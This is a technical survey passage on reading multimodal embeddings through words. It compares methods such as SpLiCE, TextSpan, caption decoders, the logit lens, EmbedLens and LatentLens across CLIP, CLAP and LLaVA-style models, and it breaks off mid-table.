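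In *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025) applied SpLiCE's method to CLAP. Their main vocabulary is the 2,000 most frequent English tags in FSD50K, a collection of more than 50,000 human-labelled sounds. Unlike the image results, theirs show almost no loss of accuracy. With 90 to 100 concepts per clip, the rebuilt embeddings scored 93.7 per cent on the everyday sounds of ESC-50, compared with 93.9 for the originals. On VocalSound, which contains sounds such as laughter and coughing, accuracy rose from 80.0 to 82.1 per cent. Slight rises on several other datasets were within the margin of error.

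Part of the difference from images may come from the longer readouts. Zhang and colleagues used three to five times as many concepts as Bhalla and colleagues, too many for a person to take in easily. The sound classes are also broader than bird species, and many of their names are common tags. The readouts did contain useful detail about groups of recordings. In a class of beach sounds, the strongest concepts besides "beach" were "splashing" and "children", which suggests the recordings came from busy beaches rather than wild ones.

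The exact words for a single clip can depend heavily on the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues built two alternative vocabularies of the same size from the FSD50K tags, one by merging synonyms and words with a shared root, the other by grouping similar tags and keeping one from each group. They then read the embedding of a recording whose human caption is "A person is pouring something metal into a dish".

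| Vocabulary | Three strongest concepts | Cosine with the original embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tags | rainstick, gold, rattling | 0.856 |
| Synonyms merged | coffee, bongo, rattle | 0.871 |
| One tag per group | coin-spinning, rattling, corn | 0.857 |

All three readouts include some form of "rattle", which fits the sound. The other words differ between readouts, and the readout with "coffee" and "bongo" has the highest cosine. A high cosine doesn't guarantee that every word describes the recording. Words that recur across vocabularies are safer to rely on.

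### Reading the parts of the encoder

SpLiCE starts from the finished embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, instead ask which parts of the encoder produced it. Attention in each layer of CLIP's image encoder runs in several parallel units, called heads, each of which draws information from the patches in its own way. Because each layer adds its result to a running vector, the image embedding is a sum:

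$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h}+\text{other terms}$$

Here $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the image embedding from patch $i$. Each contribution lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so its dot product with a description's embedding measures how much it adds to the match between the image and that description.

Only a few parts of the model contribute much directly to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the networks between the attention layers with their averages over many images, and a large CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Replacing the attention layers' direct contributions in the same way mattered only for the last four layers. Earlier layers still shape the embedding through what they pass on to later ones, but this method doesn't trace those indirect effects.

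The algorithm for naming a head, TextSpan, works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions for a large set of images.
2. Embed a pool of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and choose the description whose values vary most from image to image.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice adds something new.
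5. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, up to 60 in their tests.

Choosing descriptions by how much their match varies across images identifies what the head distinguishes. For a head that responds to the number of objects, "Image with four people" would match some photographs strongly and others weakly, while "a photograph" would match them all about equally. The method found such a head, with descriptions such as "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen". Other heads specialised in colours, shapes, letters or places. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's contribution that its 60 descriptions could express, and averaged everything else, accuracy was 72.77 per cent.

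Summing over heads instead of patches gives a map of where in the image a description applies. For a photograph that a location head matched to "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most. When used to separate objects from their backgrounds, these maps classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method in the test.

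To test whether their labels for the heads were right, Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CLIP tends to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. They took the heads they had labelled as responding to location and replaced their contributions with averages, which raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Some of this gain did not depend on the labels, since removing ten random heads raised accuracy to 57.7 per cent in the best of five trials. In a smaller model, removing the labelled heads gave accuracy only about five points higher than removing random ones.

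Not every head has a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues say that some may have no coherent meaning, may work only in combination with others, or may respond to something missing from the pool of descriptions. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models and found the larger ones generally easier to interpret. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that each head in a ResNet version of CLIP mixes several concepts, because the model has few heads for the number of concepts it learns. The paper therefore splits the heads' contributions by neuron.

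### Letting the data choose the directions

One of the thousands of available descriptions will always match a direction best, even if the direction is only noise. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether CLIP's embeddings have preferred directions. They found the main ways in which the embeddings of a large set of images vary and scored each image on them. They then applied a different random rotation to each image's scores, which keeps the scores' overall size but destroys any directions the images share. They compared how often extreme values occur in the real and rotated scores, and how close the best single rotation of each set comes to having a few large values and many near zero.

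The real scores for ImageNet photographs differed clearly from the rotated ones. As controls, Zhao and colleagues ran pictures of random noise through CLIP and also tested vectors of pure noise. Neither showed significant structure, with p-values between 0.55 and 0.81. The test therefore shows that CLIP's embeddings of real photographs, as a group, have preferred directions, but not that any particular direction corresponds to a particular word.

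Zhao and colleagues found the directions with Varimax, the rotation that makes the scores as concentrated as possible. They proved that it recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, if the concepts vary independently and produce enough extreme values. Real concepts often aren't independent (beaches and swimwear tend to appear together, for example), so the guarantee holds only approximately.

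Naming a direction can fail even when the direction is meaningful. One direction grouped photographs of butterflies feeding on flowers, and the descriptions matched. Another, which the team picked at random, grouped pictures of screws, but the best description for it in the pool was "Picture with two drumsticks", perhaps because the pool had no sentence about screws.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the directions tied to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which improved accuracy on the hardest group. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions barely changed that accuracy, so the improvement came from the removal.

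| Method | Part removed | Accuracy before, per cent | Accuracy after, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" | 48 | 60 |
| TextSpan | Heads labelled as responding to location | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Varimax | Directions tied to the background | 38.1 | 60.7 |

The figures aren't comparable across methods, because the teams used different CLIP models, and the SpLiCE test trained a classifier while the others used label matching. All three tests show that the named parts influence the model's answer roughly as their names suggest. But each team already knew that the background was the problem, so the results are weaker evidence that the methods would reveal an unknown problem.

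For sound, Zhu and colleagues centred CLAP's embeddings of recordings and their captions, then searched for pairs of directions, one for audio and one for text, along which matching items vary together most strongly. Only about 100 of the 1,024 pairs mattered. The names for the directions come from the highest-scoring captions. One direction picks out speech, another machinery, and another coins and percussion. The strongest combines traffic with birdsong, perhaps because the two often occur together in outdoor recordings.

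CLAP found the right caption for a recording about as often with only these 100 directions as with the full embedding (22.0 against 21.9 per cent). The part of a centred audio embedding in the other 924 directions still had an average length of 0.30, compared with 0.78 for the part in the first 100. Whatever the other 924 represent has almost no effect on the similarity between sound and text, so a nearest-caption readout can't show it.

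Sparse autoencoders also learn directions from data, and researchers often name each one with the word whose embedding it most resembles. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) applied them to embeddings of ten-second music clips produced by CLAP and a similar model, MuQ. A text concept often matched several directions, and the number varied by concept. Giving each direction a single word can therefore miss most of what represents a concept.

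### Explaining the choice of a label

While the methods above describe an embedding, Ozdemir and colleagues' method, EZPC, explains why one label scored higher than another. It uses a matrix $A$ that holds one direction per concept, and each direction starts as CLIP's text embedding of a phrase such as "has feathers". Multiplying the image embedding and each label embedding by $A$ gives each of them a score for every concept. To calculate the match between the image and a label, EZPC multiplies their scores for each concept and adds up the products.

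For example, suppose a photograph scores 0.3 for "feathers" and 0.1 for "metal". The label "sparrow" scores 0.4 and 0.1 on the same concepts, and "car" scores 0.05 and 0.5. The total for "sparrow" is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13, of which "feathers" contributes 0.12. The total for "car" is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.065. The method chooses "sparrow", and each concept's contribution is exact.

Training adjusts $A$ to match CLIP's label predictions while keeping each direction close to its original phrase. These aims conflict. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave more weight to the first, accuracy improved slightly but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations. At their preferred setting, EZPC stayed within about one point of CLIP on four of five datasets and lost about five points on the full ImageNet. On the bird species, where SpLiCE did badly, it scored 46.5 per cent, against CLIP's 47.4.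 The explanation accounts exactly for EZPC's decision, but that decision can differ from CLIP's, and a direction that began as "has feathers" may have drifted from that meaning during training.

GRACE, by Peirone and colleagues, learns to produce concept weights for any image or video instead of solving a new problem for each one, as SpLiCE does. Its training requires inputs that were similar before to remain similar afterwards, and each rebuilt vector to stay closer to its own original than to others, but the mixture doesn't have to match the original vector exactly. On ImageNet it scored 48.0 per cent, better than SpLiCE's 42.9 but well below CLIP's 61.9.

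Peirone and colleagues also compared GRACE with people's judgements of how similar two videos are. Similarity between GRACE's concept weights had a correlation of 0.56 with those judgements, compared with 0.52 for the original embeddings and 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights. The biggest improvement over the original embeddings was in judging whether two videos shared a location. Some of this may come from the training, which used scene-type labels to make the weights of related videos more alike.

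The vocabulary still affected GRACE's readouts. For ImageNet's rickshaws, the strongest concept was "tokyo". For oscilloscopes, digital clocks and cassette players, the top concepts included "casio g", apparently a brand of watch. These words reflect associations in CLIP or in the captions that supplied the vocabulary, so it would be misleading to read them as labels.

### Writing a sentence

A list of concepts doesn't express how they relate, so "dog", "man" and "bite" don't show who bit whom. A caption decoder can show this because it turns the embedding into a sentence. Three influential designs work with CLIP. ClipCap, by Mokady and colleagues (2021), trains a network on captioned images to convert the embedding into a few vectors, which a language model uses as a prefix to generate a caption. ZeroCap, by Tewel and colleagues (2021), needs no training on captions and uses CLIP's similarity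 score to steer a language model towards words that fit the image. DeCap, by Li and colleagues (2023), trains a decoder on text alone to reconstruct captions from their CLIP embeddings. To caption an image, the decoder takes the image's embedding instead.

DeCap's swap runs into the modality gap, because the decoder has only ever received text embeddings. Its solution is to replace the image embedding with a weighted average of stored caption embeddings. Audio researchers do the same with CLAP. If $a$ is the embedding of the recording and $t_i$ are the embeddings of the stored captions, the decoder receives

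$$\hat t=\sum_i p_i\,t_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{t_i\cdot a/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_j\cdot a/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is typically 0.01, which makes the weighting very selective. A caption with a similarity of 0.50 gets about 20 times the weight of one at 0.47. The decoder therefore works from a blend of a few existing captions, which can introduce details that are not in the image or clip.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well this step preserves the recording's embedding in CLAP. On the 100 directions that sound and text share, the blend had an average cosine of 0.77 with the recording's embedding. On the other 924, the average was only 0.10, so that part of the blend came almost entirely from the stored captions. If the captions closest to a recording of rain all mention a tin roof, the decoder may write about a tin roof even if nothing in the recording suggests one.

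Additions also come from the decoder's training. The decoder has learned how captions are usually worded, and it has to produce a complete sentence even when the embedding supports only a few words. Zhu and colleagues' results on Clotho show how well a decoder can score using these learned patterns alone. The results include ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a caption shares with a human one, and CIDEr, which gives more credit for wording that is rare in other captions.

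| What the decoder received | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| No embedding | 24.9 | 5.4 |
| Audio embedding, shifted by the average difference from text | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| Blend of stored captions | 37.5 | 42.3 |
| The 100 shared directions only | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Audio embedding, with a decoder trained on audio | 38.0 | 41.1 |

Without any embedding, the decoder scored about two-thirds as high on ROUGE-L as a decoder trained on audio, but only an eighth as high on CIDEr. Stock phrases match many human captions by chance, so a fluent, partly correct sentence is weak evidence about what the embedding contains.

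The same table shows that decoders trained only on text can match one trained on audio if the correction does more than shift the average. Keeping only the 100 shared directions worked about as well as blending stored captions, and it doesn't draw on those captions. A decoder trained and tested on only the other 924 directions of the audio embeddings scored 7.5 on CIDEr, barely more than the decoder with no embedding. ZeroCap's approach also works for sound, with CLAP guiding the choice of words, but Zhu and colleagues report that it generally performs worse than giving the decoder an embedding directly.

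## Can a language model's own vocabulary describe the image tokens it receives?

A model like LLaVA passes a grid of patch vectors to its language model, and nobody has written captions for single patches. The language model's vocabulary, however, provides a list of candidate descriptions. A researcher can compare a visual token with the embedding matrix or the unembedding matrix without training anything. The two matrices give different readouts, and studies that used different ones have disagreed about whether visual tokens resemble words when they enter the language model or only after many layers.

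### Two tables and two questions

The embedding lens shows which words a vector resembles. Yingqi Fan and colleagues apply their version, EmbedLens, first to visual tokens as they leave the adapter. For each token, they usually take the five rows of the embedding matrix with the highest cosine similarity.

A text token's input vector is a row of the embedding table, so the vector for "dog" matches "dog" with a cosine of exactly 1. A visual token can lie anywhere in the space, so if its nearest words fit the picture, the match must come from the image encoder and the adapter. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) uses an earlier variant with the dot product instead of the cosine, which can return different words for the same patch.

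The logit lens shows which word the model would output if processing stopped at a given layer. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, to study the text-only model GPT-2. It works on the hidden state $h$ after any layer:

1. Rescale $h$ to a standard size, which gives $\tilde h$.
2. Take the dot product of $\tilde h$ with the unembedding entry $u_j$ of every token.
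3. Turn these scores into probabilities with softmax:

$$p(j)=\frac{e^{u_j\cdot\tilde h}}{\sum_k e^{u_k\cdot\tilde h}}$$

After the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. After earlier layers, it is a provisional one. When GPT-2 read "model with 175", for example, the top word in some intermediate layers was "million", and later layers settled on a comma. (The real text continued with "billion".)

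The logit lens assumes that a model's intermediate layers represent information in the same way as its last layer, but training doesn't enforce this. A model could rotate its vectors between layers and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then return nonsense for every layer but the last. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to a running vector, so the vector stays the same by default, and a training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and warns that layers may represent the same feature differently. An unintelligible readout is therefore poor evidence that a vector contains no information.

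At the position of "175", the logit lens returns a guess at the next word. An image patch has no next word, and models like LLaVA aren't trained to make predictions at image positions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) interprets the probabilities at a patch as a description of its visual content, as most researchers do. The formula doesn't guarantee that this interpretation is right. Krojer and colleagues found that for pictures of written words, the lens sometimes returned a word that could plausibly come next instead of a description.

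### Which visual tokens hold an object

Neo and colleagues' founding study of this approach used LLaVA-1.5. Before trying to read visual tokens, they tested which ones the model needs to recognise an object. The information might be in the tokens for the patches that show the object, or in register tokens, which come from a few background patches and have unusually long vectors. Earlier research on image encoders had linked register tokens to the content of the whole image.

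The researchers selected pictures from COCO, a collection of annotated everyday photographs. Each picture had fewer than four annotated objects, including a small one (1,000 to 2,000 square pixels) that appeared only once. They then made a copy of each picture with noise covering that object, and kept the picture only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the copy. This left 4,318 images in which the model couldn't guess the object from its surroundings. In ordinary photographs it often can, so removing an object's tokens might have less effect there.

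To remove a token, Neo and colleagues replaced it with the average visual token from 50,000 other photographs, which has a typical length but contains no information specific to the picture. In three tests, they asked the model to describe the image, asked whether the object was in it, and asked specific questions such as "What is on the bed?" about a set of 100 hand-picked images. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong. The token counts for the first two tests are averages.

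| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gradient scores estimate how much each token contributes to the model's "Yes" when someone asks whether the object is present. Replacing the 40 highest-scoring tokens did less damage than replacing the roughly 33 tokens on and around the object. Replacing the register tokens had little effect. There were only about three per image, but the result still doesn't support the idea that LLaVA relies on them for objects.

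Replacing the object's own tokens left two-thirds of the descriptions correct, so the patches next to the object must also hold much of the information. CLIP's encoder lets every patch attend to every other, and an object's edges rarely line up with the patch boundaries.

The evidence for LLaVA-1.5 is weaker than a sample of 4,318 images would provide, because the percentages for the first two tests appear to come from only about 40 images. They are all multiples of 1/39 or, for random tokens, 1/41. However, Neo and colleagues found the same order in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, where replacing the tokens on and next to the object spoiled 83 to 96 per cent of the correct answers.

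### Object words in the late layers

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to every visual position after every layer to see whether the information there could be read as words. In the late layers, many patches decoded to words for what they showed. The readouts for a patterned sweater included "swe" and "diam", apparently the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond", and "cross", which apparently described the pattern. Those for a child's face included "look" and "gaz". In one picture, patches decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean.

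To measure this, they took 170 COCO pictures with much larger objects, about half the width and a third of the height of the image. For each picture, they chose the layer where the lens did best and measured the share of the object's patches for which the highest-scoring token was the object's name. The average share was 23.7 per cent, and the best layer was on average 25.7 of 33, counting the input. In Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 pictures, the average share was only 6.5 per cent, at layer 25.1 of 29. The models differ in size, image encoder and adapter, so the comparison doesn't show why Qwen2-VL scored lower. Choosing the best layer separately for each picture also somewhat inflates both figures.

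Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked. Training a text model pushes each hidden state towards the next word. LLaVA was never trained to predict the next word at visual positions, yet the hidden states there still moved towards suitable words.

The object words appear at about the depth where the model collects the information it needs for an answer. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position, where the model begins its answer. Blocking it in the first ten layers had no effect on performance on their 100 questions. Performance fell to 82 per cent of normal when they blocked it in layers 15 to 24, and to 67 per cent when they blocked it in all layers. The last position therefore draws on the object's tokens directly, but the model could answer most questions without this direct connection.

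Some of the words didn't describe their patches. In a picture of a bunch of apples, number words appeared at background patches, possibly as a count. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at those patches with the average token, the numbers still appeared in the readout and the model's description of the picture didn't change. The number words must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the language model's own processing, so a word's position in a logit-lens map doesn't prove that the patch there supplied it.

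### Words at the input

Neo and colleagues argued that the adapter's outputs have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, and that words emerge as the language model processes those outputs. They cited earlier work for the first claim and didn't compare visual tokens with the embedding matrix themselves, although they also found no matches when they applied the logit lens to LLaVA's early layers.

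Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar view in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They connected an image encoder to a frozen language model through a single matrix, and found that its outputs didn't decode directly into descriptions of the image and that the translation happened deeper in the language model. But their encoder had learned from images without captions. An encoder trained with captions, such as CLIP, might well produce vectors closer to words.

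Yingqi Fan and colleagues tested this on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an InternVL3 model and a Qwen2.5-VL model, using COCO's object labels. They counted a label as found if it was among the five words nearest to any of the image's visual tokens. In the early and middle layers of all these models, EmbedLens found more labels than the logit lens. Fan and colleagues concluded that the visual tokens contain much of the information about objects before the language model processes them.

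Their figures for individual tokens are much lower. Only about 2 per cent of the visual tokens inside an object's bounding box retrieved the object's label at the input. The share rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off at around 10 per cent after layer 7. So the language model's layers bring visual tokens closer to the right words, much as Neo and colleagues thought, but some tokens are close from the start.

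### What counts as a match

The same visual tokens can have a low success rate per patch and a high one per image, because an image needs only one patch to retrieve the right label. If an object covers 100 patches and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of retrieving its label, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring patches look alike and so are not independent.

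| Researchers | Lens and place | What they counted | Result, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Logit lens, best late layer of LLaVA-1.5 | Object patches whose top word was the label | 23.7 |
| Neo and colleagues | Logit lens, best late layer of Qwen2-VL-2B | Object patches whose top word was the label | 6.5 |
| Yingqi Fan and colleagues | Embedding lens, input | Object tokens that retrieved the label | About 2 |
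| Yingqi Fan and colleagues | Embedding lens, after layer 7 | Object tokens that retrieved the label | About 10 |

Both teams also counted a readout as correct only if it gave the annotated label. A sweater patch that gives "diam" fails if the label is "sweater" or "person", even though the readout is more informative than the label. When Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words fitted the picture, it accepted an average of 32 per cent of embedding-lens readouts and 24 per cent of logit-lens readouts across 15 models.

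The top word can also be uninformative. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that a logit lens on the late layers (26 to 28) often decodes image patches as commas, "a" or "in". Removing a component that text representations share, which is similar to mean-centring, produced words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" instead. But the lens then no longer shows what the model would output at that layer, because the model doesn't remove the component.

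Another solution is to look below the top word. nostalgebraist had already recommended this for GPT-2, where the eventual answer often ranked near the top several layers before it came first. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, built a method for images, VELens, entirely on ranks. To test whether a patch contains evidence of "yellow", it ranks the whole vocabulary with the logit lens and compares "yellow" only with rival colours:

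$$s=\frac{\text{number of rival words ranked below the target}}{\text{number of rival words}}$$

Suppose "green" ranks 300th, "yellow" 400th, "red" 900th and "blue" 2,000th. "Yellow" ranks above two of the other three colours, so its score is 0.67, even though none of the four would appear in a list of the top five words. At each layer, VELens combines these scores across the object's patches, and it passes the results to a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

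On more than 6,000 photographs, the method scored 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL when combined with the strongest test for the object itself. The score is the probability that a case with the right object and attribute ranks above one without them, so guessing would give 0.5. Neo and colleagues' 6.5 per cent came from a different, smaller Qwen model, but the contrast still suggests that counting only top words greatly understates the information in the image tokens. Veikherman and colleagues also found that the layer where the evidence becomes accessible depended on the model and the attribute.

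The ranks are more limited in scope, however, because someone has to name "yellow" and its rivals in advance, and the classifier needs labelled examples. A lens that returns the top five words can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Strong evidence in the ranks also doesn't mean that the model will use it. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that LLaVA had encoded the right object and attribute in 84 per cent of the cases where it answered wrongly.

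The two teams disagree partly because they counted different things and partly because their lenses suit different layers. The unembedding matrix suits the last layers, so Neo and colleagues' lens was weakest at the input, where the teams disagree. The embedding matrix suits the input, but it may be a poor reference for visual tokens even there, because they seem to more closely resemble hidden states from the middle layers when they enter the model, as both Krojer's and Yingqi Fan's teams found.

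### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Averages over all patches also hide differences between them. Yingqi Fan and colleagues grouped visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a common reference token. Some groups were nearly identical in every photograph. The researchers divided the tokens into three kinds.

Sink tokens are named after attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. One type comes from CLIP's encoder, where these tokens have unusually long vectors (a length above 75 in the last layer). When tokens of this type were averaged within each image, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images. The second type starts to act as a sink only after the language model's second layer, when two particular values in the hidden state reach at least 20 times the typical size. The per-image averages of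 these tokens already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at the input.

Dead tokens make up about 30 per cent of all visual tokens. They too are almost the same in every image, but at every layer they receive less than 8 per cent of the attention that text positions give to the image. Their nearest vocabulary entries are mostly punctuation and word fragments. The remaining 60 per cent or so are alive tokens, which vary with the image and have more meaningful nearest entries.

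The vocabulary entry nearest to the average sink token from CLIP is "igh", and the one nearest to the other type of sink is "jav". Neither describes anything in an image. A lens always returns some token, and if the same vector appears in every image, the same token will too. Yingqi Fan and colleagues therefore used "igh" and "jav" as tags to find the sinks in new images.

The tags were unreliable for individual tokens. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, found that many tokens in the "jav" group were nearest to some other word, so the method wrongly classed them as alive. The word nearest to a group's average isn't necessarily nearest to each member. Comparing tokens directly with the averages of the sink and dead groups fixed this but misclassified many alive tokens, which were closest to the dead average. The classification agreed well with the original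 groups only after they added an average for alive tokens.

This second error also matters for interpreting the readouts. Yingqi Fan and colleagues describe alive tokens as clustering near text, partly based on a two-dimensional plot of the embedding space. Kim and colleagues found that alive tokens form their own group, clearly separate from text, and suggest the modality gap as the reason. An alive token may have a sensible nearest word and still be closer to a dead token than to any word.

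Yingqi Fan and colleagues tested whether the sink and dead tokens are useful by deleting them at the input and running LLaVA-1.5 on 12 benchmarks. All scores are out of 100.

| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
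| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Deleting the sinks made no difference, which agrees with what Neo and colleagues found for register tokens. Deleting the dead tokens slightly improved the average, almost entirely because the model became better at locating objects from a description. Deleting the same number of alive tokens worsened performance in every category. The embedding lens therefore identified tokens the model could do without, at least while all the others were present.

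Kim and colleagues tested three existing methods that speed up a model by discarding visual tokens, and had each discard half of them. Protecting the alive tokens improved results by a little over 1 per cent with all three. Protecting the dead tokens, which forced each method to discard others instead, made almost no difference with two methods and improved results by 0.93 per cent with the third. A single dead token receives little attention, but there are so many that together they receive a noticeable share of it, and discarding most of them may change how the rest interact. Kim and colleagues don't take this as evidence that dead tokens contain useful information about the image, but it does mean that a token with a meaningless readout isn't always safe to delete.

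The three-way division may also be specific to LLaVA-1.5. In their supplementary material, Yingqi Fan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL show no such repetitive groups. The dead tokens in LLaVA-1.5 form late in CLIP's encoder, from about layer 21, before they reach the adapter or the language model. They look like a product of that encoder, and the figure of 60 per cent alive can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

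### Several attributes in one patch

The five nearest words to an alive token sometimes describe different things, such as an object and its colour. To find out how much one patch can convey, Yingqi Fan and colleagues made 70 test images, 30 of objects and 40 of characters, some of them on a coloured background. In each image, the object or the few characters fitted exactly inside a single patch. For each image they asked the model what was there, what colour it was and how many there were.

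The model recognised only six of the objects, and for five of them it also gave the right colour and number. Yingqi Fan and colleagues conclude that one visual token can hold several attributes and that the language model can use each of them. Six objects are a small sample for this conclusion, and in the published examples the right number is always one, which is also the most likely guess. How well the model read characters depended on the vocabulary. It could read "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack", but did much worse with strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the language model splits into several tokens.

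Even when an object fits in one patch, attention in CLIP's encoder can copy information about it to other patches before the adapter processes them, so more than one visual token may carry that information. Neo and colleagues had already found that LLaVA could often still identify an object after they replaced every visual token at its location. A stricter test would be to replace every visual token except the object's with averages and ask the same questions.

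The colour answers show information moving in the other direction. When characters and background had different colours, the model tended to give the colour of the background. In one image, a "9" appeared on a green background. EmbedLens readouts for its patch included "9", "nine" and "integer" but nothing related to green at any layer, yet the model answered that the 9 was green. It gave the same answer after the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed with the colour around the digit.

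## Does comparing with words in context reveal more?

Both vocabulary tables represent each word in isolation. The embedding matrix has one row for "orange", whether the text is about a fruit or a coat, and that row is the reference at every layer, while hidden states change with context. In the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, the cosine similarity between a text token's hidden state and its own input vector was often below 0.4 by layer 4, so the embedding matrix is a poor reference at that depth even for text. A visual token that matches none of its rows may still resemble the model's representation of a word within a sentence.

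LatentLens tests for this resemblance. Its reference vectors are the hidden states of words in real phrases.

### An index of words in phrases

The phrases come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions ("multiple cows standing in a field", for example). Krojer and colleagues build and use the index as follows:

1. Run 2.99 million phrases through the language model, without any images.
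2. At eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end), save the hidden state of each token together with its phrase.
3. Keep at most 20 hidden states per vocabulary token at each layer, chosen at random.
4. For a visual token at any layer, compute its cosine with every saved hidden state from all eight layers.
5. Return the five closest, each as a word within its phrase.

A saved hidden state reflects only its own word and the words before it, so the vector for "clocks" can contain information about the tower in "large tower with clocks" but not in "clocks on a large tower". If the matching token is a fragment, the lens joins it to its neighbours to make a whole word.

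The phrases contain 26,862 distinct tokens, so the index holds at most about 537,000 vectors per layer. Building it takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model. A search then takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

### Nine controlled models and a GPT-5 judge

Krojer and colleagues combined three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with three image encoders. Two encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, were trained on captioned images, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. For each of the nine pairs, they froze both models and trained only an adapter, on 96,000 examples with captions averaging 167 words. They also tested six finished models from other developers.

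For each model and layer, GPT-5 judged 100 patches from 100 photographs. For each patch, it received the photograph, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words that one of the lenses had returned. It could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea) or global (present elsewhere in the picture). A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one word. The input left out LatentLens's phrases, partly to keep the comparison fair and partly because whole phrases led GPT-5 to find associations where there might be none.

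To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported $\kappa$ of 0.68 means that GPT-5's agreement with the human labels was roughly two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It implies a chance agreement of about 51 per cent, and GPT-5 differed from the human labels in about one case in six.

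### Higher scores at almost every layer

Averaged over all 15 models and all layers, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32 per cent with the embedding lens and 24 per cent with the logit lens. The embedding lens's score depended heavily on the language model: it was 34 to 62 per cent with OLMo but less than 20 per cent with Qwen2. The logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in the early layers of the nine controlled models, then rose to between 60 and 80 per cent in OLMo's late layers. LatentLens scored between 60 and 85 per cent almost everywhere, but it fell to about 53 per cent at the final layer of some OLMo models, where it has no clear advantage. Each score for one model at one layer comes from only 100 patches, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points.

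The tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, still scored only 6 to 25 per cent on four of the pairs, while LatentLens scored 62 to 77 per cent. The correction learns to reproduce the model's final output at each position, and that output may not describe the patch.

On pictures of written words, LatentLens returned the words in the image, while the logit lens sometimes returns the word likely to come next. For example, at one patch, with OLMo and CLIP, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

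Scores for the six finished models varied much more:

| Model | Interpretable with LatentLens, per cent |
|---|---|
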